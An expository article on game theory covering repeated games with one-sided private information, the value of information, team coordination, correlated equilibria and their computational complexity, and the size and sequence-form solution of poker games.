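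In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, worked out how much players lose when using private information reveals it. They did this in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls that Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn had helped bring together a group of theorists, including Harsanyi and Selten, to study the strategic side of arms control. The reports were very hard to obtain until a book collected them in 1995, but a field had already grown out of them by then.

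### One secret, many rounds

Chance picks one of two payoff tables, the first with probability p, and only player 1 learns which. The players then play that table over and over. In each round player 1 chooses a row while player 2 chooses a column, and both then see these choices but not the payoff. The game is zero-sum, with each cell giving the amount that player 2 pays player 1, and both players care about the average payment per round in the long run. Each round taken alone is a static game, but player 2 updates a belief about the table after seeing each row.

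*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives the example of a conflict in which one side can understand the other's internal communications. That side would like to act on every message, but the enemy may then realize that someone is listening.

Here is a game in which player 1 should hide everything. Each table has a single cell that pays 1, and p is 1/2.

| | First table: left | First table: right | Second table: left | Second table: right |
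|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one round, player 1 should choose top with the first table and bottom with the second. Player 1 then wins 1 with probability 1/2, whichever column player 2 picks, so the game is worth 1/2. But if play continues, player 2 can infer the table from the row player 1 chose. From then on, player 2 plays right after seeing top and left after seeing bottom, and player 1 never wins again.

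Player 1 can instead toss a coin to choose the row each round, whichever table is in use. Player 2 then learns nothing about the table, and player 1 averages 1/4 per round for as long as the game lasts. In the long run player 1 can't do better and should therefore play as if they didn't know the table.

Let u(p) be the value of a round if neither player knew which table was in use. Both would then play the average of the two tables, with weight p on the first and 1 − p on the second. In the hiding game, this average table has p in the top left, 1 − p in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so u(p) = p(1 − p).

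### The concave envelope

By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the long-run average value of the game is cav u(p), where cav u is the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. If u is plotted as a curve over beliefs from 0 to 1, cav u is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of it. More exactly, for any margin of error, each player has a single strategy that secures an average of cav u(p), within that margin, in every game that is long enough.

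In the hiding game, u is concave, so the string lies on the curve everywhere and the value at p = 1/2 is u(1/2) = 1/4.

If the signs are reversed, so that player 1 loses 1 in the cells where it used to win 1, player 1 can avoid any loss by choosing bottom with the first table and top with the second. Player 2 learns the table after one round but can't use the knowledge, because every cell in player 1's row is zero. The curve is now u(p) = −p(1 − p), which dips below zero between its ends, so the string runs straight across at zero. A player 1 who didn't know the table would lose 1/4 per round.

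Revealing private information can be the best policy even when the opponent profits from it. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, use a game in which player 1 averages 5 in the first round by choosing the best row for the true table. This choice reveals the table to player 2, who then holds player 1 to 4 in every later round. That is still much better than the 2.5 per round player 1 would get by hiding the information.

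In the third kind of game, player 1 should give a hint.

| | First table: left | First table: middle | First table: right | Second table: left | Second table: middle | Second table: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals the table, player 2 chooses middle against the first table and left against the second, and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 hides it, player 2 chooses right, which averages 0 in both rows, so player 1 again gets 0.

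Suppose player 1 chooses one row at the start and plays it forever. Player 1 chooses top with probability 3/4 if the first table is in play, and with probability 1/4 if the second is. After seeing top, player 2 believes the first table is in play with probability 3/4. Player 2's three columns then give player 1 average payoffs of 3, 1 and 1, so player 1 gets at least 1 on average. The same holds, with the tables exchanged, if player 2 sees bottom.

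The reason is the shape of the curve u(p), which here is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. It has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and falls to 0 between them at p = 1/2. The string passes over this valley at height 1.

| Game, with p = 1/2 | Neither player knows | Player 1 knows, one round | Player 1 knows, endless play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
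| Signs reversed | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinting game | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The information is worth what player 1 gains over the figure in the column where neither player knows. The one-round figure is correct for endless play when the signs are reversed. In the hinting game it is twice the long-run figure, and in the hiding game it is 1/4, although the information is worth nothing per round in the long run.

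### Splitting a belief

Half of the theorem's proof is a recipe for player 1. Suppose player 1 wants player 2 to end up with belief p₁ with probability λ₁, and with belief p₂ with probability λ₂. A player 2 who knows the strategy and uses Bayes' rule can't be led upward on average, so the beliefs must satisfy

λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ = p.

Player 1 can produce any pair that meets this condition by sending signal s with probability λₛpₛ/p if the table is the first and λₛ(1 − pₛ)/(1 − p) if it is the second. In the hinting game, λₛ is 1/2 and the target for "top" is 3/4, so Player 1 sends "top" with probability (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 1/2 = 3/4 if the table is the first and 1/4 if it is the second, as above.

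After the signal, player 1 ignores the true table and plays the average table for the new belief, which guarantees u(pₛ) in every round. The overall average is λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂). With the best split, this average equals the height of the string above p.

### A limit on how much beliefs can move

The other half of the proof is that player 1 can't get more than this by leaking information slowly and profiting throughout. Before each round, the average of player 2's possible next beliefs equals the current belief. So the expected squared change in the belief during a round equals the rise in the expected square of the belief. That expected square starts at p² and can never exceed p, so the expected squared changes add up to at most p − p² = p(1 − p), however many rounds there are. At p = 1/2, this limit is 1/4.

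Player 1 can beat u at the current belief only by letting the row depend on the table, and that moves the belief. If M is the largest payoff in either table, ignoring signs, the extra gain in a round is at most 2M times the expected change in the belief. Over T rounds, the average expected change is at most √(p(1 − p))/√T. The beliefs average to p, so the average of u along the way is at most cav u(p). The value of the game with T rounds therefore satisfies

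v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + 2M√(p(1 − p))/√T.

In the hiding game with 100 rounds, this puts the value at no more than 1/4 + 1/10.

This argument assumes that player 2 knows player 1's strategy. In a game of fixed length, this doesn't change the value, because by the minimax theorem the value is the same whoever commits first. But a real player 2 can't compute the belief without knowing that strategy. In Sorin's simple solution, player 2 plays an optimal strategy for the one-round game, then one for the two-round game, then one for the three-round game, and so on, each time forgetting what happened before.

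A more direct strategy comes from David Blackwell's 1956 work on games with several payoffs at once. In the hiding game, player 2 tracks the average amount they would have paid under each of the two tables and tries to keep both averages at or below 1/4. If player 1 chooses top with frequency x, player 2 can choose left with frequency 1 − x, which makes both averages x(1 − x), at most 1/4. Player 2 doesn't know x in advance, but Blackwell proved that they can succeed by continually steering the averages back toward the target, with an expected overshoot that shrinks like 1/√T. For other games, the two targets are the heights, at p = 1 and p = 0, of a straight line that touches the envelope at the actual p.

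Player 2 never has to interpret player 1's moves under this strategy, so player 1 can't profit by making them misleading.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side (2025)* extends the theorem to other payoffs that depend only on how play goes eventually, proving that the most player 1 can guarantee is still the concave envelope of u.

### When the end is in sight

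With a known last round, player 1 can hide the table until then and use it once, when revealing it does no harm. In the hiding game this gives an average of 1/4 + 1/(4n) over n rounds. Jacquemet and Koessler computed the exact values for a version of the game with payoffs ten times larger. Scaled to the payoffs used here, the values are 0.5, 0.375, 0.333, 0.321 and 0.307 for one to five rounds. Hiding until the last round is optimal for up to three rounds. With four or five, player 1 does slightly better by leaking a little earlier. In the hinting game, the value is 2 with one round and 1 with two or more.

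Private information can be valuable in total even when its value per round shrinks to zero. Renault describes a game, due to Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in which u is zero for every belief, so the long-run average payoff is also zero. But as T grows, √T times the average value per round of the T-round game approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the point with probability p to its left. At p = 1/2 that height is about 0.4, so the informed player can expect to win about 4 units in total over 100 rounds and about 40 over 10,000.

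People find it hard to hide what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler had pairs of participants at the University of Strasbourg play such games for one to five rounds. When the informed players should have hidden the table, the uninformed players' choices matched the table more often than they would have under optimal play. Informed players averaged 0.314 in the two-round hiding game, against a theoretical 0.375, and 0.265 in the five-round game, against 0.307. The information still didn't hurt them, since players in the same role averaged 0.25 over two rounds and 0.21 over five in a control treatment where neither player knew the table.

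### Bluffing, slow-playing and a new deal

Slow-playing means checking or calling with a strong hand to conceal it. Poker players who slow-play or bluff are doing what player 1 does in the hinting game. Player 1 usually chooses the row that matches the table, but chooses the wrong one a quarter of the time.

The condition on averages applies to bets as well. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 bets a jack 1/9 of the time and a king 1/3 of the time. If player 2 has the queen, player 2's probability that player 1 has the king is 1/2 before any move, 3/4 after a bet and 3/7 after a check. Player 1 bets with probability 2/9, so the average after player 1's move is 2/9 × 3/4 + 7/9 × 3/7 = 1/2. Because the average has to stay at 1/2, a player whose bets suggest a strong hand must have checks that suggest a weak one.

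In poker, the dealer shuffles between hands, so whatever a player gave away about a card is useless to the opponent once the hand is over. In Jérôme Renault's 2006 model, the payoff table can also change between rounds, and only player 1 sees the changes. If the table in the hiding game stays the same from one round to the next with probability a, the long-run value of the game is a/(4a − 1) for a between 1/2 and 2/3.

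| Probability that the table stays the same | Long-run value |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (a fresh draw every round) | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 3/7 |
| 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 1 (the table never changes) | 1/4 |

If the private information is drawn afresh every round, as in a new deal, player 1 should use it fully each time and gets the one-round value of 1/2. A bet that reveals something about a player's card can therefore hurt that player only in the current hand, where the opponent can still fold, call or bet in reply. However, a poker player's habits, such as how often they bluff, carry over from hand to hand, and an opponent can learn them over an evening.

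The problem is surprisingly hard when the payoff table is neither drawn afresh each round nor fixed for the whole game. Let a be the probability that the table stays the same from one round to the next. For a slightly above 2/3, the known formula for the game's value is an infinite series, and in 2018 Renault still listed the value at a = 0.9 as an open question. In *Solving two-state Markov games with incomplete information on one side*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2020) give an algorithm for the limiting case where rounds follow each other very quickly, and derive from it when the informed player should use the information.

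### Secrets on both sides

Poker also differs from these games because both players have private information. Aumann and Maschler studied the case in which the payoff table depends on two independent draws and each player sees one of them. The most that player 1 can guarantee may then be less than the least that player 2 can hold them to. In an example from Mertens and Zamir, player 1 can guarantee only −1/4 in endless play, while player 2 can't hold player 1 below 0.

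In Sorin's account of the proof, the gap arises because each player can wait for the other to reveal information first. Against any fixed strategy of player 1, player 2 can play without revealing their own secret until they have learned almost everything that strategy will ever reveal, and only then start using it. Player 1 can do the same against any fixed strategy of player 2. Both players want to be the one who waits, and an endless game has no last round by which either must stop.

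With any fixed number of rounds, the game has a finite table of complete plans and therefore a value. Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge as the number of rounds grows, but the endless game can still lack a value. Von Neumann's reduction of a game to one choice of plan still works for the endless game, but his minimax theorem doesn't apply because it assumes finitely many plans.

An endless game can have no value even when the informed player's knowledge has only a small gap. In an example by Sorin and Zamir, player 1 knows the table, but only player 2 knows the probability with which chance selected it. Player 1 is therefore unsure what player 2 believes, and the game has no value.

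### Losing by being known to know

In all the zero-sum games above with a single informed player, the information is worth at least zero. Player 1 can always play as if uninformed, and that strategy guarantees the same minimum payoff whatever player 2 expects. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) report in *'I Don't Want to Know!'* that zero-sum games with common beliefs are the only class of games in which information never hurts the player who gets it. In other games, information can hurt the player who gets it, the other player, or both.

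Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* retells a small example by Osborne. Chance picks one of two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses a column, at the same time and only once. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's in the first state, using 0.1 for a number that Osborne leaves unspecified. In the second state, the middle and right columns are swapped.

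| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

If neither player knows the state, middle and right each give player 2 an average of 0.15 against top and 1.5 against bottom. Left gives 0.2 against top and 2 against bottom, so player 2 chooses left, player 1 chooses bottom, and both get 2.

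Now suppose player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows this. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 does best by playing right in the first state and middle in the second. Player 1 would get 0 from playing bottom, so player 1 plays top. Player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3, and player 1's from 2 to 1.

Player 2 is worse off because player 1 knows that player 2 is informed. If player 2 had learned the state in secret, player 1 would still have chosen bottom and player 2 would have received 3. Promising to ignore the information would not help player 2, because the promise is not credible. A player 2 who knows the state and expects bottom would break it to get 3 instead of 2.

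Used-car dealers face the same difficulty in George Akerlof's 1970 analysis, which Wheeler also cites. Customers know the dealer can tell good cars from bad, so they may refuse to pay more than the price of a bad one. Dealers respond by sharing what they know through certificates and warranties.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that seeing the first move hurts the second mover in games where going first is an advantage. They also prove that almost any game can be changed slightly so that a player gets more information but a lower payoff, unless the modeller restricts which changes count. By contrast, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002), in *Positive Value of Information in Games*, identify a class of games in which more information benefits every player. In these games, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for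 every player as any other.

People seem to understand that having information can work against them. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* reports experiments in which participants chose whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play, and their partner heard about the choice before play began. Participants recognized that declining the information could lead their partner to cooperate more.

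A person deciding alone has no opponent to give information away to. Leonard Savage argued that free information can't make such a person worse off on average, because they can ignore it and choose as they would have without it. I. J. Good formally proved this in 1967, assuming that the person has definite probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, keeps the same preferences and maximizes expected utility. Wheeler accepts the mathematics but argues that the conclusion can fail for people who have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. An example is someone who would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if Germany wins the World Cup, but wouldn't sell it for less than 90.

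In arms control, where the theory began, the two sides' interests are only partly opposed, so an informed player may want the other side to believe a signal. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proposed equilibria in which player 1, the informed player, signals something about the state at the start. Both players then follow an agreed pattern of moves, with punishment for departing from it. In any given state, player 1 must do equally well from every allowed signal, since otherwise player 1 would always send the most profitable one. Robert Samuel Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk proved in 1995 that such an equilibrium always exists in two-player games where one player is informed.

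Aumann and Maschler also found a way for two players who prefer different agreements to choose between them at random without trusting each other. Each player secretly picks one of two moves with probability 1/2. They adopt one agreement if the moves match and the other if they don't. As long as one player picks this way, the other can't change the odds.

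## What changes when players form a team or receive advice during play?

Partners on a team can toss a coin together to keep an opponent from guessing what they will do. By Kuhn's theorem, it doesn't matter whether a single player with perfect recall makes random choices before play or during it. For a team, the timing can change the value of the game. The timing also matters when players get advice from an outsider.

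### Two partners and a secret coin

Two partners each choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice, while an opponent tries to guess what they chose. The partners win if their choices match and the opponent guesses wrong.

Suppose the partners independently choose heads with probabilities p and q. If the opponent guesses heads, the partners win only if both choose tails, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If the opponent guesses tails, they win with probability pq. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so at least one of them is 1/4 or less. An opponent who knows p and q can therefore limit the partners' chance of winning to at most 1/4. The partners can achieve 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin.

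If they instead toss one coin together before play and both choose the side it shows, their choices always match. The opponent, who hasn't seen the coin, guesses wrong half the time, so the partners win with probability 1/2. They can't do better, because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time.

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, analyze the same game with the opponent's calls relabelled, and point out that without a shared coin it matters who commits first. If the opponent commits first, the partners can both pick the side the opponent guesses less often and win at least half the time. If the partners commit first, they can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap in a two-player zero-sum table, but it assumes that a player can randomize between any two plans, and partners with separate coins can't randomize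 between "both heads" and "both tails".

The loss grows with the size of the team. By the same argument, n partners win half the time if they share a coin, but only with probability 1/2ⁿ if they toss separate coins. *Dicey Games* also solves an intermediate case with three partners, in which each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third partner can't see. Each partner sees two numbers and chooses heads if both are at least α, and tails otherwise. All three choose heads if every number is at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three choose tails if at least two numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The two probabilities are equal when α is about 0.347, and the team then wins with probability about 0.278. If only one pair shared a number and the third partner tossed a separate coin, the team would win with probability 1/4.

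### A player who keeps forgetting

The two partners want the same thing, so we can treat them as one player who moves twice. But this player lacks perfect recall, because at the second move it doesn't know what it did at the first. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) explains that in a card game with private hands, one player acting for both partners would have to forget one hand before playing from the other, then remember it again a move later. The two defenders in bridge are in this position because the rules forbid them to tell each other their cards.

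Kuhn's theorem fails for such a player. The shared coin is a mixed strategy that gives probability 1/2 to "heads, heads" and 1/2 to "tails, tails". To copy it, a behaviour strategy would always have to choose heads at the second move after heads at the first, and tails after tails. But both positions are in the same information set, so a behaviour strategy must use the same probabilities at both.

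The forgotten information can also be something one partner saw. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it only to partner 1, who then publicly announces 0 or 1. Partner 2 and the opponent each guess the number. The team wins 1 unit if partner 2 is right and the opponent is wrong, and otherwise loses 1.

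The opponent learns as much from partner 1's announcement as partner 2 does. Without a shared coin, the team wins at most a quarter of the time, so its average payoff is at most −1/2. With one, the partners can agree that partner 1 will tell the truth if the coin shows heads and lie if it shows tails. Partner 2 then always knows the number, while the opponent learns nothing and is right half the time, which raises the team's average payoff to 0.

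### Computing a team's strategy

Team members who can talk privately during play don't have this problem. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) notes that two poker players who secretly show each other their cards act as a single player with perfect recall. The fast methods for two-player zero-sum games then apply.

If the members can agree on a plan only beforehand, the calculation is much harder. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that it is NP-hard even for a team of two, so an algorithm that is fast in every case would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Zhang and colleagues determined exactly how hard the problem is when both sides are teams. Under standard conjectures, it is harder than when a team faces a single opponent with perfect recall, and it is harder still if the members of each team can't use a shared coin flip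 to coordinate.

One solution is to replace the team with an imaginary coordinator, who sees only what every member knows and remembers every instruction given so far. In the guessing game above, the coordinator doesn't see the number. They tell partner 1 to announce either the truth or the opposite, hear the announcement, and tell partner 2 what to guess. Kuhn's theorem and the usual algorithms work again because the coordinator never forgets anything.

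The drawback of using a coordinator is the number of possible instructions. If a team member might hold any of ten cards and has two possible actions, the coordinator must choose an action for each card, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options for one move. Carminati and colleagues reduce this number by merging situations that the coordinator can treat alike. The size of their representation is at most roughly the number of positions in the tree times (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where b is the largest number of actions at any decision and k measures how much the members know that their partners don't. With two actions, the factor is 81 for k = 3 and 177,147 for k = 10. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low.

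### Advice that arrives too early

Players with different interests can also gain from a shared random draw, but each must want to follow it. In Robert Aumann's 1974 concept of correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies, one per player, from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

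Suppose two people each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If they choose differently, both get 0. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. When they randomize independently in equilibrium, each gets an average of 2/3. A mediator who tosses a coin and sends both to the same concert gives each an average of 3/2. Neither wants to disobey, since going to a different concert from the other player would give them 0.

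*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) adds one move to this game. Before the concerts, player 1 may stop and take 5/4. If the mediator recommends a concert only after player 1 has decided, player 1 expects 3/2 from continuing and does so. But if the mediator gives player 1 a complete plan at the start, and that plan is "continue, then Stravinsky," player 1 knows that following it will yield only 1, and stops.

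Correlated equilibrium has two versions for game trees, which differ in when players receive advice. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives each player a complete plan before play. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator still draws all the moves beforehand, but a player learns each recommended move only on reaching the information set where it applies. *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees* (Forges and von Stengel, 2002) introduced this second version, and *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) developed it further.

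Von Stengel and Forges illustrate it with a student who wants to work for a professor. The student is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and only the student knows which. The student sends the professor one of two signals, X or Y, which have no built-in meaning and don't affect the payoffs. The professor then accepts or refuses. The table lists the student's payoff first.

| | Professor accepts | Professor refuses |
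|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Accepting a student at random gives the professor an average payoff of 5, and refusing gives 6. The professor would like good students to identify themselves, but a bad student would send the same signal.

Giving the student a complete plan doesn't help. Suppose the plan is "send X if good and Y if bad". Both types want to be accepted, so both would send whichever signal is more likely to succeed. The student therefore obeys only if the two signals are equally likely to succeed, given the plan. Under every plan the mediator might hand out, the professor must accept good and bad students with the same probability, α. Compared with refusing, accepting gains the professor 4 with a good student and loses 6 with a bad one. The average change is α(4 − 6)/2 = −α, so the professor would rather refuse everyone unless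 α is 0. In every normal-form correlated equilibrium, the professor therefore accepts nobody, and the student gets 0 and the professor 6.

If the advice instead arrives move by move, the mediator can secretly pick X or Y at random as a password. The mediator tells a good student to send the password and a bad student to send a separately drawn signal, which matches the password half the time. When the student sends a signal, the mediator tells the professor to accept if the signal matches the password and to refuse otherwise.

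A good student obeys the mediator, because the other signal leads to refusal. A bad student knows nothing about the password, so each signal succeeds half the time and disobeying gains nothing. Two in three students who send the password are good, so accepting them gives the professor an average of 20/3, more than the 6 from refusing. A student who sends the other signal is certainly bad. On average, the student gets 3½ and the professor 6½, so both are better off than without the mediator.

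Giving the student the complete plan "send X if good and Y if bad" ruins this scheme because a bad student learns the password from it. The table of complete plans cannot represent advice that arrives during play. To include such advice, a modeller has to add the mediator's draw to the game tree as a chance move, which creates a new game with a larger table.

A mediator's advice can't change the average payoff in Kuhn poker or any other two-player zero-sum game, because each player can ignore the advice and still guarantee the game's value.

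### Finding one equilibrium, and finding the best one

For a game given as a table, a linear program whose unknowns are the cell probabilities can quickly find a correlated equilibrium, including one with the highest total payoff. The table for a game tree may have exponentially many cells, and how hard it is to find an equilibrium depends on when players receive advice.

| Advice arrives | Finding one equilibrium | Finding the highest total payoff |
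|---|---|---|
| move by move | polynomial time | polynomial time for two players if there are no chance moves or only public ones; NP-hard in general |
| as a complete plan | polynomial time for any fixed margin of error; unknown for exact answers | NP-hard even for two players without chance moves |

All these results assume perfect recall.

Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2008 how to find one extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, in games with any number of players and with chance moves. They used Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope" method. When advice arrives move by move, a player can disobey only at the information set they have reached, so the number of equilibrium conditions stays polynomial even though the number of cells in the payoff table doesn't.

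The method searches for a set of weights on the possible acts of disobedience under which every combination of plans gives a positive weighted gain. No such weights exist, because for any weights the players have independent random strategies whose weighted gains cancel out exactly. The ellipsoid algorithm tries one set of weights after another, and for each set the method computes such strategies, which rules out part of the search region. After polynomially many rounds, the region is too small to hold a solution. Some mixture of the computed strategies is then a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the proportions.

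*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether an extensive-form correlated equilibrium can exceed a given total payoff is NP-complete in general, so the best equilibrium is hard to find. The known polynomial-time methods cover two-player games without chance moves and two-player games where both players see the result of every chance move, but not games where cards are dealt privately.

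For complete plans, the same paper describes trees of modest size in which every best equilibrium must mix exponentially many combinations of plans. Florian Horn strengthened the result in 2026, showing that with chance moves the problem is complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can exist, whatever the answer to P versus NP. This reverses the situation in tables, where the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium.

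### One complete-plan equilibrium

For a long time, nobody knew how to efficiently find even one normal-form correlated equilibrium of a large game tree. A player can disobey by replacing any recommended complete plan with any other, so there are exponentially many equilibrium conditions as well as exponentially many cells in the payoff table.

In 2023, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and separately Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich, found new ways to approximate a correlated equilibrium by letting simulated players learn from repeated play. A player's swap regret is the most they could have gained by replacing each plan, every time they used it, with one substitute chosen for that plan. If every player's average swap regret is small, the record of their play is close to a correlated equilibrium. Earlier methods needed a number of rounds that grew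 with the number of plans. The new ones reach any fixed margin of error in polynomial time.

Learning methods that reduce swap regret are slow to reach a small margin of error. Their average swap regret after T rounds shrinks only like 1/log T, so halving it means squaring the number of rounds, for example from a million to a trillion. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that in some game trees, any learning method needs exponentially many rounds to bring swap regret down to a margin that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power. Other ways of computing an equilibrium could still be faster.

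*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* gives a faster method for games in which all players see everything that has happened, except for simultaneous choices. For a fixed number of players, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the error. The method works backward from the end and, at each stage, uses only correlated equilibria in which a player expects about the same payoff whatever the advice is. A player who reads the complete plan early therefore learns nothing worth acting on. In the concert game, always recommending Bach meets this condition, but the coin toss doesn't, because player 1 expects 2 after "Bach" and 1 after "Stravinsky". The method doesn't extend to games with private cards.

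Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, showed that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game written as a payoff table, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their procedure first computes independent strategies that are extremely close to a Nash equilibrium. It then keeps a small number of the plan combinations these strategies use and solves a linear program to find their exact probabilities. For any game with the same tree as Kuhn poker, whatever its payoffs, the procedure needs at most 85 of the 4,096 combinations.

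For a two-player game, finding an answer limited to even fewer combinations, at most 49 for a tree of this shape, is in general exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Without such a limit, it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

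## How large does the one-shot form become, and how do algorithms avoid it?

The full payoff table for Kuhn poker has 64 rows and 64 columns, which a computer can handle easily. But a player with k information sets and two actions at each has 2ᵏ complete plans, so every extra information set doubles the number of plans.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards and two betting rounds. It has 288 information sets, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker, and more than 10⁸⁶ possible plans. That figure seems to count combinations of both players' plans, since 2²⁸⁸ is about 5 × 10⁸⁶. No computer could store a table with that many cells.

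### Counting hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages of three, one and one. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage. The two-player game is called heads-up. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises.

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts the limit game's information sets by multiplying, for each round, the number of card combinations a player could have seen by the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision. In the last round, there are 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and shared cards and 5,670 such betting sequences. Their product, 3.186 × 10¹⁴, is more than 99% of the game's total of 3.194 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The game has about 990 times as many states, 3.16 × 10¹⁷, because the opponent could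 have any of 990 hands in the last round.

Suits have no rank in poker, so hands that differ only in how the suits are labelled can be played the same way. Merging them reduces the number of information sets to 1.38 × 10¹³.

In no-limit hold'em, players may bet almost any whole number of dollars up to everything they have. Johanson calculated the size of three versions used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two of them are strategically very similar because each player starts with 200 times the big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. One has $400 stacks and a $2 big blind, and the other has $20,000 stacks and a $100 big blind. The second version allows 50 times as many bet sizes, which raises the number of information sets from about 10⁴⁸ to about 10¹⁶².

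| Game | Information sets | Digits needed to write the number of plan combinations (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 4 |
| Leduc hold'em | 288 | 87 |
| Limit hold'em | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| No-limit hold'em, $400 stacks | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| No-limit hold'em, $20,000 stacks | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2 × 10¹⁶¹ |

The last column assumes only two actions at each information set, so it underestimates the size for hold'em. Even for limit hold'em, the number of cells in the payoff table would have nearly a hundred trillion digits.

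### Weights on sequences of moves

A behaviour strategy is much shorter than a list of plans. In Kuhn poker, player 1 needs only six probabilities, one for each information set. But the chance that player 1 checks a queen and then calls a bet is the product of two of these probabilities. Farina's *Introduction to Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that such products make the payoff nonlinear in a player's own strategy, so linear programming doesn't apply.

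The sequence form fixes this by treating each product as a single unknown. A sequence is a list of one player's own actions up to some point in the game, together with what the player had seen when taking them. For each card, player 1 has the sequences "bet", "check", "check, fold" and "check, call". Across the three cards that makes 12, and the empty sequence, which stands for not having moved yet, brings the total to 13. Player 2 also has 13, since for each card they may check or bet after a check, and fold or call after a bet.

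Each sequence gets a weight w, which is the probability that the player takes all of those actions when the game gives them the chance. For each of player 1's cards, the weights must satisfy

w(bet) + w(check) = 1,

w(check, fold) + w(check, call) = w(check).

These are flow constraints, meaning that the weights on the actions at an information set must add up to the weight that reaches it. Any non-negative weights that satisfy them describe a strategy, and dividing w(check, call) by w(check) gives the probability of calling.

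The expected payoff is now a sum over the thirty endpoints of the tree. Each term is the 1/6 probability of the deal, times the payoff at that endpoint, times one weight from each player. The payoff table for sequences has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, of which only 30 are non-zero, one for each endpoint, while the table of complete plans has 4,096 cells.

Player 1 wants the weights that do best against player 2's best reply. Let v₁ to v₆ be what player 1 gets from the hands that reach each of player 2's six information sets, counting each hand with its probability. Player 2 will choose whichever action makes this amount smaller, so each v can be no larger than what player 1 would get from either action. When player 2 has a queen and faces a bet, for example, the two conditions are

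v ≤ [w(bet with jack) + w(bet with king)]/6 if player 2 folds,

v ≤ [2w(bet with king) − 2w(bet with jack)]/6 if player 2 calls.

The linear program maximizes v₁ + … + v₆ subject to twelve conditions like these and the flow constraints. The maximum is −1/18, the value of the game. The two right-hand sides above are equal when player 1 bets kings three times as often as jacks, as in Kuhn's solution. In games where player 2 may move more than once, the condition for an early decision also includes the v's for the later decisions it leads to.

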